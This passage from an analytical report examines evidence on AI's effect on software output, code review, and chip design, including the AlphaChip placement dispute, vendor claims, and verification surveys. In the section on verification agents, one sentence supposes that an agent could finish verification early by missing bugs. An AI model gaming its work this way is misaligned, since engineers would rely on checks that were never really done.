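Neither tool significantly increased the number of completed issues, or of the larger projects that issues are grouped into. For agents, Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12%. If pull requests rose by 23%, the data can't distinguish between finished work rising about half as much and not rising at all.

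Chen and Stratton tested whether engineers were closing the same number of issues but tackling bigger ones. They trained a model to predict how long each issue should take an engineer, and found no change in the average prediction. This measures the size of the issues but not the quality of the work. Extra tests, clearer documentation or a more reliable feature would not change the number of issues closed.

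Flat output would still be a productivity gain if firms produced it with fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment and can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff. Their estimate for engineers is less precise, and a fall of up to 13.8% remains possible.

### A company that ordered its engineers to double their output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company placed no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so this is close to a best case.

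It reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. But some of that rise occurred among all developers at the same time, whether or not they used AI. Relative to colleagues in the same months, developers opened about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and about 1.46 times as many at the level of accumulated use they had reached by April 2026. He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied pull requests by 1.5 to 2.1 overall, depending on how much of the shared rise it caused. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because their estimates of a single average effect range from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

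Developers don't seem to have raised their pull request counts by splitting work into smaller pieces, as people can when a company sets a target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes rose faster than routine maintenance. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Developers probably did more work, but these checks don't measure what it was worth. Some of the extra bug fixes may have repaired mistakes in AI-written code.

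The link between accumulated use and output is hard to interpret. In the main model, doubling the number of AI-written lines a developer has ever accepted is associated with only about 1.7% more pull requests a month. This means steeply diminishing returns, but He and colleagues built that shape into the model by using a logarithm. The average gain changed little with time, at 1.32 times after three months, 1.27 after six and 1.41 after nine. Gains did vary with how heavily developers used the tools. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Busy developers may use more AI because they have more to do, so the tools may not have caused all of that difference.

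The spending data show diminishing returns more directly. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The company was therefore spending more than ten times as much on Claude Code per pull request. The spending may still have been worthwhile. If it caused the whole increase, each additional pull request cost roughly $45, excluding other AI tools and staff time.

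He and colleagues also found no clear extra gain for AI users after the releases of Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. Demirer and colleagues saw a sharp rise after Opus 4.5, but they used a different comparison. He and colleagues compared AI users with coworkers who weren't using AI in the same month, and by the end there were only 36 such people. Any benefit that reached the whole company at once, such as better automated review, would cancel out, so this method could easily miss a real improvement. Demirer and colleagues compared users with developers from a year earlier, which could exaggerate the improvement because any general rise in activity in late 2025 would count as an effect of the model. Neither study gives a reliable figure for the return to a better model.

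### Whether code review is the bottleneck

Chen and Stratton attribute the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The problem was larger at the company with the doubling target, where total pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

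It coped by relying less on human reviewers. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%. Developers didn't reverse earlier changes at a higher rate, and AI-written changes weren't followed by more bug fixes than new features. These measures are some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they would miss problems that take months to appear. The shift to automated review also shows that review limits output only as long as a company requires people to do it.

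In a study of public projects presented at the software engineering conference ESEM, Awan (2026) compared 669 developers who had adopted AI agents with 228 developers in projects where no agents were active. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive among the adopters, but much the same happened in the comparison group. Awan concludes that a wider change in how people develop software explains the trend better than agents do. However, the adopters wrote pull request descriptions that were 77% longer, and they tested slightly more.

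This weakens any claim that agents made reviewers careless. It weakens Chen and Stratton's explanation less, because they found the opposite pattern, with reviews getting longer and more demanding relative to firms that hadn't yet adopted. Awan's comparison group may also have been using AI, since developers can use it on their own machines without any agents being visible in the project. Demirer and colleagues took their comparison group from the previous year because of this problem.

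Other studies of public projects disagree about the trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that people who review agents' code approve more of it and scrutinize it less over time, though that would be reasonable if the agents were improving. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that oversight has increased. Among merged pull requests written by agents, the share that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human-written ones. They also found that agents' work gets either more or less independent review than human work, depending on whether the person who started the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author.

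Longer reviews don't prove that review limits output, either. In its commentary on an earlier version of Chen and Stratton's study, Jellyfish suggests that teams may instead be waiting for decisions about what to build, spending the time they save on testing and old problems, or using AI mainly on low-priority work. A direct test would be to add reviewers or automate review at randomly chosen teams and measure whether they finished more. The company with the doubling target came closest to this. Pull requests kept rising when it automated review, but it didn't choose teams at random, and He and colleagues had no record of finished features. Review is probably one of the bottlenecks in commercial software, but nobody has shown that it is the main one.

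### What the counts miss

Faulty software counts as output until someone has to withdraw it. Scientific American reports that DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, found that teams using more AI were more likely to have to reverse or patch changes after release. *A Few Pages of Markdown* cites an earlier study of projects that adopted Cursor, in which warnings from code-checking tools rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%. Complex code is slower to change, so later work may take longer and offset some of the initial gain. Counts of releases and issues would overstate AI's benefits in these cases and understate them if AI made each release larger or more reliable.

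They also miss software that nobody releases. A script that a researcher writes to run one experiment never becomes a product, and may need no review beyond a check that it works. The share of a coding gain that is lost between writing code and releasing it may therefore overstate the share lost in research, where the code only has to produce a trustworthy result.

All of this evidence is old relative to how quickly the tools change. The *Science* study's data end in 2024. Demirer and colleagues studied people who adopted agents by December 2025, Chen and Stratton's records end in March 2026, and the data from the company with the doubling target end in April 2026, two months after the release of Opus 4.6. METR's fixed-task pilot found that people worked considerably faster with the later model Fable 5. Pass-through could rise quickly if newer agents also do more of the reviewing and testing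 that limited earlier gains, or fall further if they mostly write more code for people to check.

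## Judging a claim that AI lays out chips better

Experts have argued for years about whether AlphaChip, Google's AI system for placing a chip's large components, does better than methods from the 1980s. Chip layouts should be easier to judge than software, because engineers can measure a chip's speed, power use and area. Google uses AlphaChip to help design its tensor processing units (TPUs), the chips behind much of its AI work, so a real improvement would feed back into AI research.

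### Macro placement as a game

Engineers divide a large chip into dozens of sections called blocks. A block can contain a few hundred large components, called macros, and millions of small cells. AlphaChip places the macros by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many sequences of moves, gets a score for each, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring moves more likely. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, set up the game as follows:

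- The *state* is the information the program has at each step: how the components connect, where the earlier macros went, and the size of the next one.
- An *action* is a choice of grid square for that macro. The grid averages about 30 rows and 30 columns, and the program can't choose squares without enough room.
- The *reward* is zero until the last macro is down. Other software then roughly places the small cells, in clusters, and the program receives one score for the whole layout:

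reward = −wirelength − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

The formula estimates wirelength by taking the smallest rectangle around each set of points that a wire must connect and adding its width to its height. Points at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 5) fit in a rectangle 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is about 7. Congestion measures how many wires share the space in the most crowded tenth of the grid, and density measures how tightly components fill it.

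This reward is only a proxy for the quality of the finished chip. Commercial software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate a layout, and the program needs tens of thousands of scores to learn from, so Google used a score that a computer can calculate quickly.

AlphaChip's reward leaves out power and timing. The chip's clock sets a deadline for each signal, and engineers report how late the latest signal is (the worst negative slack) and the combined lateness of all late signals (the total negative slack). Short wires generally help with both power and timing, but one long wire in the wrong place can slow the whole chip. On one of Google's blocks, an older program called RePlAce produced wires 9% shorter than AlphaChip's, but its latest signal was 193 picoseconds late, compared with 11 for AlphaChip.

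### What Google claimed

Mirhoseini and colleagues said in *Nature* that their system took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable" to human ones in all key metrics. They pre-trained the system on 20 blocks for 48 hours, then ran it for up to six hours on each of five TPU blocks it hadn't seen. They compared its layouts with those by Google's own engineers and those from RePlAce, software that treats components as electric charges that push each other apart.

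The detailed results are more mixed than that summary. The signal that arrived latest was less late in AlphaChip's layouts than in the engineers' on all five blocks, but the total lateness of all signals was higher on three. AlphaChip's wires were 2.3% shorter on average, ranging from 6% shorter to slightly longer. RePlAce did worse, and three of its five layouts missed the requirements for timing or congestion.

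An earlier version, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), also compared the system with simulated annealing. This method makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve the score. It also accepts some that worsen the score, which helps it escape dead ends, but it does this less often as the run goes on. Given the same number of CPU-hours, annealing produced wires 14.4% longer and congestion 24.1% higher than Google's system did. Both figures are based on proxy scores, and Google reported no final timing or power for the annealed layouts.

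### The retest

Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California San Diego tried to reproduce AlphaChip's results and found that annealing and human engineers generally did better (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, 2023). Markov (*Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, 2024) combined the group's results with an unpublished study by a second team at Google and concluded that AlphaChip hadn't improved on existing methods. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (*That Chip Has Sailed*, 2024) replied that Kahng's group hadn't run the method as *Nature* described it.

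All sides had a stake in the outcome. Markov had co-written the unpublished study and worked at Synopsys, which sells chip design software. Cheng and Kahng helped develop RePlAce, and Goldie and colleagues were defending their own system. Markov's article also alleged research misconduct, which Goldie and colleagues deny. *Nature* investigated the concerns about the paper, let it stand, and published an addendum in September 2024.

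Kahng's group then ran a larger test, partly to answer the reply. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025, covers three open designs with 133 to 324 macros, each in three manufacturing processes. The group used the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024 and took every layout through to final routing.

Annealing's layouts had shorter wires than AlphaChip's in seven of these nine cases and used less power in seven, though the power difference was never much more than 2%. AlphaChip's layouts had less total lateness in most cases (Cheng and colleagues count six, but their results table shows five). Layouts from a commercial Cadence placer had shorter wires than AlphaChip's in all nine cases and less total lateness in six. Human engineers' layouts had less total lateness than AlphaChip's in all nine.

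These are the results for one design, a processor called BlackParrot, in a 12-nanometer process. Lower is better in every column.

| | Proxy cost | Wirelength (AlphaChip = 1) | Power (AlphaChip = 1) | Total lateness (clock periods) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.825 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 42.7 | 51 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.683 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 45.5 | 9 hours |
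| RePlAce | 1.002 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 143.9 | 10 minutes |
| Commercial placer | 0.876 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 138.9 | 17 minutes |
| Human engineers | 1.105 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 15.4 | under 12 hours |

Annealing has the best proxy cost, the commercial placer has the shortest wires, and the human layout has by far the least lateness despite the worst proxy cost. The human layout's pattern also held across all nine cases, where it scored worse than AlphaChip's layout on the proxy but better on total lateness. An AI system could therefore score much better than people on proxy cost and still produce slower chips.

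Cheng and colleagues also ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts of one design by proxy cost and by each final metric. The rank correlation was 0.40 for wirelength, 0.32 for power and 0.09 for total lateness. At 0.09, the layout with the better proxy cost has less lateness in only about 55% of pairs.

Goldie and colleagues had objected to a similar finding in the 2023 study, arguing that a weakly correlated proxy can still be useful and that the study covered only layouts with good scores, in an old 45-nanometer process. The new test uses a 7-nanometer process but still leaves out layouts with poor scores. It is good evidence that the proxy can't be used to pick the fastest of several decent layouts of that design, but it doesn't test whether the proxy can separate decent layouts from terrible ones.

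### Pre-training, computing power and convergence

The most important objection to the 2023 study was that it had skipped pre-training. Goldie and colleagues reported that on Ariane, a public processor design, a model without pre-training took 48 hours to come close to the result a pre-trained model reached in six. Kahng's group had followed Google's instructions, which said that training from scratch worked as well or better, and Google hadn't yet released a pre-trained model.

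The objection had some merit. In the updated study, pre-training shortened AlphaChip's wires on BlackParrot by 16% to 31%, depending on the process. Without pre-training, AlphaChip failed to learn at all on two large designs. But the nine-case comparison already includes this benefit, and pre-training saved little time on Ariane.

Public data can't show how well AlphaChip works on Google's own chips. Google trained the released model on TPU blocks, and Kahng's group applied it to quite different designs, so it might do better on another TPU block. Markov suspects that Google's test blocks closely resembled its training blocks, but nobody outside Google can check. Training on earlier versions of a block would be sensible, because engineers revise their designs repeatedly. Good results would then support a much narrower claim than that AlphaChip places unfamiliar chips well.

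Goldie and colleagues also said the 2023 study had used too little computing power, with 26 processes gathering experience instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors (GPUs) instead of 16. The updated study used 256 processes, kept the 8 GPUs and ran for longer. This was probably enough, since on Google's public version of Ariane, Cheng and colleagues got a proxy cost of 0.761 from AlphaChip, better than the 0.787 Google had published. Annealing did better still, at 0.750. AlphaChip also used far more computing power than the other methods. For BlackParrot in the 45-nanometer process, it took 21,507 CPU-hours, counting each GPU as ten CPUs, compared with 896 for annealing and under 3 for the commercial placer.

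The third complaint was that the 2023 study ended training while the model was still improving. Markov answers that Google's instructions didn't require longer training, and that training longer improved some final metrics and worsened others. The updated study doubled the length of training and restarted failed runs at least twice. Even so, of two runs with identical settings, one could succeed and the other fail.

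Across nine successful runs on one design, AlphaChip's proxy cost stayed between 0.934 and 0.965, but total lateness ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. A timing comparison based on one layout per method could easily come out differently if repeated, which weakens the timing results for both Google's five blocks and the nine public cases. The differences in wirelength are more reliable because wirelength varied by only about 1.5% from run to run.

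### Starting positions from commercial software

Before AlphaChip starts, other software groups the small cells into clusters. Google adjusted these clusters using rough component positions from a Synopsys tool, a step that the *Nature* paper didn't mention. Markov argued that AlphaChip's results therefore depended on commercial software, and cited the 2023 study's finding that using these positions improved key metrics by 7% to 10%.

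Goldie and colleagues replied that the program never sees these positions. They also said the 2023 study's test was flawed because it removed the information by placing every component at a single point, which ruined the clusters. When they skipped the adjustment on a TPU block, wirelength changed by less than 1%.

The updated study by Cheng and colleagues supports Google on this. With newer code and a 7-nanometer version of Ariane, AlphaChip's wires were 3% to 7% shorter without the positions from commercial software. Google should have reported using those positions, but they don't seem to explain how well the current system performs.

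### Baselines and undisclosed chips

Google's original version of annealing was weak. The second Google team gave it more kinds of moves and a better starting layout, and reported that it then beat AlphaChip. According to Goldie and colleagues, an internal committee found that the data didn't support this team's conclusions. That disagreement matters less now that Kahng's group has published its own annealing code and others have replicated its results. This code runs 80 searches at once and periodically replaces them all with copies of the best eight. On a version of Ariane enlarged to 532 macros, it produced wires 12% shorter than AlphaChip's, in 10 hours instead of 189.

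The evidence on how AlphaChip compares with commercial placers conflicts. In May 2020, Google had engineers rank layouts of 20 TPU blocks by their final metrics, without knowing which method had produced them. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Software licenses prevented Google from publishing the details. Goldie and colleagues also objected that Kahng's group had used a commercial tool released years after AlphaChip. In response, the group tested 2019 and 2020 versions of the Cadence placer on one design and got similar results.

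Both findings could be right. Google had trained AlphaChip on TPU blocks, and a commercial placer may need careful setup to do well on them. The blind comparison is the best evidence in AlphaChip's favor, because it used final metrics and a fairly large sample. But nobody outside Google can check how well its engineers set up the commercial tools.

Undisclosed test chips have made results hard to judge throughout the dispute. Google didn't publish its five TPU blocks or say how many macros each contained, so outsiders can't tell whether they were typical. Goldie and colleagues complained that Kahng's group had tested designs in outdated manufacturing processes and hadn't shared the files needed to repeat its main results. In its updated study, Kahng's group added designs in an open 7-nanometer academic process and published its data. The group also converted Google's public Ariane design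 into a standard format, but Google's file lacks the information needed to measure timing.

Google could narrow the remaining gap in the evidence by publishing more results on public designs, but when Communications of the ACM asked for AlphaChip's benchmark results, Google didn't provide them. There is strong public evidence that AlphaChip isn't the best general-purpose placer, but much less about whether Google is right to use it on TPUs.

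### A rising series of gains

Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports better layouts with each new TPU generation. AlphaChip placed 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, which Google sent for manufacture in August 2020, then 15 blocks of the v5p and 25 of Trillium, in October 2022. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, the wires in AlphaChip's layouts were 3.2% shorter than in human experts' layouts on the v5e and 6.2% shorter on Trillium.

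The gain nearly doubled in two generations, but this doesn't show increasing returns, because Google hasn't said how much computing power, training data or staff time went into each generation. If those inputs tripled while the gain doubled, returns were diminishing.

The average could also have risen without any improvement in AlphaChip. If it still saved 3.2% on 10 blocks like the original ones, and saved 8.2% on 15 blocks that suited it better, the average over all 25 would be 6.2%. Trillium's design may also have left more room for shorter wires, or engineers may have put less effort into layouts they expected AlphaChip to replace. To separate these effects, Google would have to run the old and new versions of AlphaChip on the same blocks, alongside annealing and a commercial placer.

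Markov suggests that Google may have used AlphaChip on blocks where layout mattered little, to support its own technology. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, given how much money depends on TPUs, and say they spent a long time earning the TPU team's trust. Use in a real product is good evidence that the layouts work, but it doesn't establish that another method would have done worse.

Even a real 6.2% reduction in wirelength would save less than 6.2% of power. In the public tests on the two larger designs, switching from AlphaChip's layout to the commercial placer's reduced power by roughly 0.1% to a little over 0.5% for each 1% reduction in wirelength. At those rates, wires 6.2% shorter would save about 0.6% to 3.5% of a block's power, though the ratio may differ for TPUs.

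### Newer placers and tests of the finished chip

*Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024) scores AI placers on the timing, power and area of the final design. Markov describes a comparison of this kind from China that tested seven methods on 20 circuits. The machine-learning methods did worse than RePlAce and other conventional optimizers, but the comparison didn't include AlphaChip.

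Developers of new placers often report only measures taken before routing. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement-learning systems published since AlphaChip generally reported results on old contest circuits, without power or timing figures from after routing. *See it to Place it* (2026) uses vision-language models, which process both images and text, to guide macro placement. It measures wirelength after placing the small cells. This is more realistic than a score based on rough clusters, but it doesn't measure timing or power.

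Other researchers are trying to fix the reward. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) argues that systems trained mainly on wirelength often fall short of experts, and presents a method that learns a reward from expert layouts instead. This makes sense given the retest, where human layouts had poor proxy scores but good timing. However, a program that learns what experts prefer may struggle to surpass them. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) lists other systems that learn from routing results or aim to improve final power, performance and area.

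### What to demand of the next claim

A fair comparison gives each method the same total amount of computing, including pre-training. In the *Nature* paper, pre-training took 20 machines 48 hours, or 960 machine-hours, while placing a block took 16 machines up to 6 hours, or up to 96 machine-hours. Pre-training triples the machine-hours per block when spread over the five test blocks, but adds only a tenth when spread over a hundred. Developers should therefore say how many blocks they will use one pre-trained model for. If a commercial placer finishes in 17 minutes, testers should also use the rest of its computing allowance to try many different settings.

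The baselines should include a current commercial placer, a well-tuned annealing program and human engineers, and the developers should report the engineers' working hours. Specialists in each rival method should set it up, because the developers of a new system have little reason to get good results from its competitors. Every layout should go through final routing before anyone compares timing, power and area. The comparison should include several runs of each automated method, including failed ones, because a single AlphaChip run can be unusually good or bad.

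At least some of the test designs should be open and use a modern process. Developers should also publish enough about the training blocks for others to check that the test blocks aren't near copies of them. If a company's best evidence comes from confidential chips, it could let outside engineers run the competing methods on them and repeat Google's blind ranking.

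## Judging AI in the rest of chip design

Placing macros is one step in designing a chip, and companies now sell AI tools for most of the others. The strongest evidence on these tools comes from controlled comparisons, in which researchers run several methods on the same task and publish the results. Weaker evidence comes from published cases, which each describe one real chip in enough detail for outsiders to check some of it. Vendor statements are the weakest, because they give a number with little detail on how it was measured. But the controlled comparisons mostly cover small pieces of a chip, while the claims about whole chips and engineering teams come mainly from companies with a commercial interest.

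### Writing hardware code

In 2023, Nvidia's ChipNeMo project further trained general-purpose language models on the company's own chip documents and code. Nvidia tested the models on answering engineers' questions, writing scripts for chip-design software and summarizing bug reports. The tests measured the quality of the models' answers, not whether engineers worked faster.

Benchmarks have since become more realistic. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025) introduced CVDP, a set of 783 problems that human experts wrote in 13 categories of design and verification work. The best models of mid-2025 solved at most 34% of the code-generation problems on the first attempt. They were especially weak at writing testbenches, the programs that feed inputs to a design and check what comes out.

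Older benchmarks, such as VerilogEval, mostly test short, self-contained code. According to *ACE-RTL* (2026), the problem statements and code in CVDP are several orders of magnitude longer, and CVDP better separates strong models from weak ones. Leading models still scored fairly low on it in March 2026, according to *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026), and apparently nobody had yet tested agents on it as its designers intended, with the freedom to edit files and run tools. Coding models have improved a lot since mid-2025, so the 34% is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

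A low score on the first attempt matters less if someone can easily tell good answers from bad ones. If each attempt had an independent 34% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one correct answer 87% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model fails some problems every time, but recognizing the correct answer is the bigger difficulty. Some benchmarks, such as VeriThoughts, check answers by mathematically proving that the model's code behaves the same as a correct reference design. A new chip may have no reference design, so engineers need good tests, which are what the models of 2025 were worst at writing.

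### Designing a circuit by trial and error

The strongest evidence is for arithmetic circuits. When a chip adds two numbers, each bit may carry a one into the next, as in addition by hand. The simplest circuit passes the carry along one bit at a time, which can take 63 steps for 64-bit numbers. Engineers can shorten this by working out the carries for groups of bits. For each group, the circuit needs to know only whether the group produces a carry by itself (g) and whether it would pass on a carry that came in (p). Two neighboring groups then combine as follows:

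g = g_high OR (p_high AND g_low)

p = p_high AND p_low

The same rule works however the circuit groups the bits. It can combine them into pairs, then fours, then eights, and cover all 64 in six steps, which is faster but takes more gates. A huge number of arrangements lie in between, and each trades area against delay differently.

Roy, Raiman and colleagues (*PrefixRL*, 2022) trained a reinforcement-learning program at Nvidia to search these arrangements without human examples. The program built circuits on a grid, and synthesis software, which turns a design into logic gates, measured the results. For the same delay, its 32-bit adders were up to 16.0% smaller than existing designs, and its 64-bit adders were up to 30.2% smaller. Programs trained with open-source tools also designed adders that, when built from an industrial library of gates, were smaller and faster than a commercial tool's.

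This is better evidence than most claims about AI in chip design, because the methods were tested on the same task and the program learned from measurements close to what engineers care about, while AlphaChip learned from a much rougher proxy. The 30.2% is a best case, though, and applies to one kind of circuit. If adders took up 2% of a chip, making them 30% smaller would shrink the chip by 0.6%.

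### Searching for better tool settings

EDA programs have many settings, such as how tightly to pack the cells or how much power to give up for speed. Twenty settings with three options each would give about 3.5 billion combinations, and a single run on a large block can take many hours. Synopsys and Cadence, two of the largest EDA companies, have tools that decide which combinations to try. Synopsys's DSO.ai uses reinforcement learning to do this, and Cadence's Cerebrus is similar.

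The figures for these products are vendors' statements. Synopsys (2023) announced that customers had used DSO.ai in 100 commercial tape-outs (designs sent for manufacture). The memory maker SK hynix said that in one project the tool had reduced cell area by 15% and the size of the die (the finished piece of silicon) by 5%. *AI delivers better chips* (2023) quotes the chipmaker STMicroelectronics as saying that DSO.ai more than tripled its productivity in exploring designs, and mentions power savings of up to 25% among customers. Converge Digest reports that by 2026 Cadence was crediting its AI tools with a part in more than 1,000 production tape-outs.

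In SK hynix's figures, the percentage reduction in die area was only a third of that in cell area, probably because a die also contains memories, external connections and other parts that a change of settings doesn't shrink. Similarly, STMicroelectronics's threefold increase in the speed of exploring designs doesn't necessarily mean that its teams finish chips three times as fast.

As with AlphaChip's use in TPUs, the tape-out counts show that customers trust these tools with real products, but not how much the AI adds. Measuring the AI's contribution would require comparing the tools with an ordinary search method given the same number of runs.

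### Agents that design and verify

The newest tools are agents that write code, run the EDA programs, read the results and try again. Synopsys (2025) reported gains for an early assistant. In 2026, Cadence claimed larger gains for an agent called ChipStack, as did Synopsys (2026) for an agent that runs the whole verification process.

| Tool | Reported gain | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
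| Synopsys assistant, September 2025 | 35% higher productivity in formal verification | One unnamed customer |
| Cadence ChipStack, February 2026 | About 10 times less verification effort "in some areas" | Altera, a chipmaker |
| Cadence ChipStack, 2026 | Verification 4 to 10 times faster on selected projects | Several customers, according to Converge Digest |
| Synopsys verification agent, July 2026 | Up to 50 times faster to verified code, with 20% more coverage | Synopsys |

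The figures in this table measure different things, so they don't show a rise from 1.35 to 50 in less than a year. The 35% describes engineers' productivity across a type of work, while the larger figures are for selected projects or the best result. The baseline in Synopsys (2026) is also unclear. The comparison is with "traditional verification workflows" that don't use its agent technology, which could be anything from engineers writing tests by hand to a heavily automated process.

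These reports come from vendors and their customers, not from controlled trials of chip engineers like those METR ran with programmers. A trial could randomly assign similar blocks to teams with and without agents. It should measure both the hours spent and the bugs found later, because an agent can finish verification early by missing bugs.

Startups have made broader claims. According to Wallstreetcn's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, Architect Labs says its AI designed and verified an AI accelerator called Redwood in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. Redwood runs language models on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can rearrange after manufacture. This is evidence that Redwood's logic works. The company projects that a manufactured version would deliver 3.4 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices.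 But specialized chips often beat more general ones at the tasks they are built for, whether or not AI designed them.

Architect Labs says it can change the specification and have a new, verified design running within 48 hours, unless it has to test the whole chip, which takes as long as the EDA software needs to run. So the agents have already reached a bottleneck that writing code faster won't remove.

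Another startup's AI-designed processor, Frostbite, delivers 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core, a simple processor that runs instructions in sequence. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that the ratio falls to 3.83 on the 15 test programs that AI hadn't tuned, so some of the 4.59 may come from better software rather than the processor. All of these tests took place before manufacture.

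Much of the other news is about money and partnerships. Ricursive Intelligence, which the AlphaChip team founded, reached a $4 billion valuation, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026). The company's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* presents a variant of the model behind its chip design platform and reports a score of 80.52 on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of coding agents. The score is good for a fairly small model, but the test doesn't measure chip quality. In September 2026, Synopsys and OpenAI signed a multi-year agreement to build a chip design model called GPT-Synopsys (Synopsys, 2026). The same month, Synopsys introduced Autopilot, a set of seven agents. In *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, Downing (2026) expected the agents to become generally available by the end of the year.

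### OpenAI's first chip

Jalapeño, which OpenAI designed with Broadcom to run language models, is the best-documented recent case of AI-assisted design at full scale. OpenAI (2026) says the companies went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and that its models accelerated parts of the work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from when OpenAI began hiring the team. Huxiu puts a typical design cycle at 18 to 24 months. Jalapeño was therefore developed 1.1 to 2.7 times as fast as usual, depending on which start date and typical cycle length are used.

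Some unknown part of that is due to AI. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as a sign that AI is speeding up chip design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. According to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, it is unclear whether the companies used AI extensively.

OpenAI claims more specifically that AI assistance reduced the area of the chip's matrix engine by 10% and of its vector units by 8%, and improved their timing and power use. But the timing and power gains, and probably the area reductions, are measured against initial versions of the same blocks. Engineers would normally improve on those versions without AI, so the figures don't show how much smaller the blocks are than a good team would have made them on its own.

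Shan and colleagues watched Jalapeño run in OpenAI's lab, where it produced more output per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips on several models. OpenAI supplied the numbers, and Jalapeño has newer memory than Blackwell. Still, OpenAI seems to have made a competitive chip despite the fast schedule.

### Why verification takes half the time

A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 pairs of inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10^22 years. Most of a chip is harder to test than a multiplier, because its behavior also depends on what happened earlier. Engineers can simulate only a tiny sample of cases, so they track coverage, which is the share of the code and of planned situations that their tests have reached. Proofs cover every case, but only for the properties that engineers think to prove.

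Testing each block separately isn't enough either. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out that a product can fail under real conditions even when every block is correct and coverage is complete. For example, a memory controller's designers might assume that requests stop while the chip is saving power, but the software's developers might assume that the controller will store any requests sent during that time. Both work as intended, but data is lost when they run together. Unlike a software company, a chipmaker often can't fix such a mistake by sending out an update.

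The best-known figures on verification come from a survey by the Wilson Research Group and Siemens, which sells EDA tools. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* covers 604 participants, 320 working on fixed-circuit chips and 284 on FPGAs. Verification takes an average of 49% of project time for fixed-circuit chips. Only 5% of the participants working on these chips reported first-silicon success, meaning the first manufactured version was good enough to go into production. In 2024 the figure was 14.4%, already the lowest in over twenty years, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*.

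Writers on chip design often put verification at 70% of a project's effort, but the survey's author found no credible source for that figure. The survey's average was 49% in 2007 and 56% in 2010 and 2012. It was 53% in 2018, according to Siemens' *IC/ASIC Resource Trends*, and is now back at 49%. In 2024 Siemens changed how it recruits participants, so small differences from earlier years may not mean much. But verification has stayed at roughly half of project time for almost two decades, even though the tools have improved a lot. Engineers seem to have used the better tools largely to check more complicated chips.

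AI hasn't obviously changed that. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants said they used AI beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% said it was broadly integrated into their verification work. The survey's definition of AI includes older machine-learning and optimization methods, so many of the 82.8% may not be using agents. Participants most often reported better productivity and faster debugging, but these are self-assessments, and the same kind of self-assessment misled METR's programmers.

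Heavy use of AI tools has not so far been enough to keep first versions of chips from failing more often. But the fall in first-silicon success doesn't show that AI is making chips worse. Designs have also become more complex, with more processors, software and security features, and Siemens says its data can't identify a cause.

### A tenfold gain in a hypothetical schedule

Suppose a chip takes 24 months. The specification takes 3 months, writing the code 3, verification 10, layout 4, and manufacturing and testing the first chips another 4. These numbers are invented, except that verification takes half of the 20 months of design, in line with the survey. If the stages follow one another, Amdahl's law gives these results:

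| Stages that become ten times faster | Total time | Speedup of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 1.00 |
| Code writing | 21.3 months | 1.13 |
| Layout | 20.4 months | 1.18 |
| Code writing and layout | 17.7 months | 1.36 |
| Verification | 15 months | 1.60 |
| Code writing, layout and verification | 8.7 months | 2.76 |

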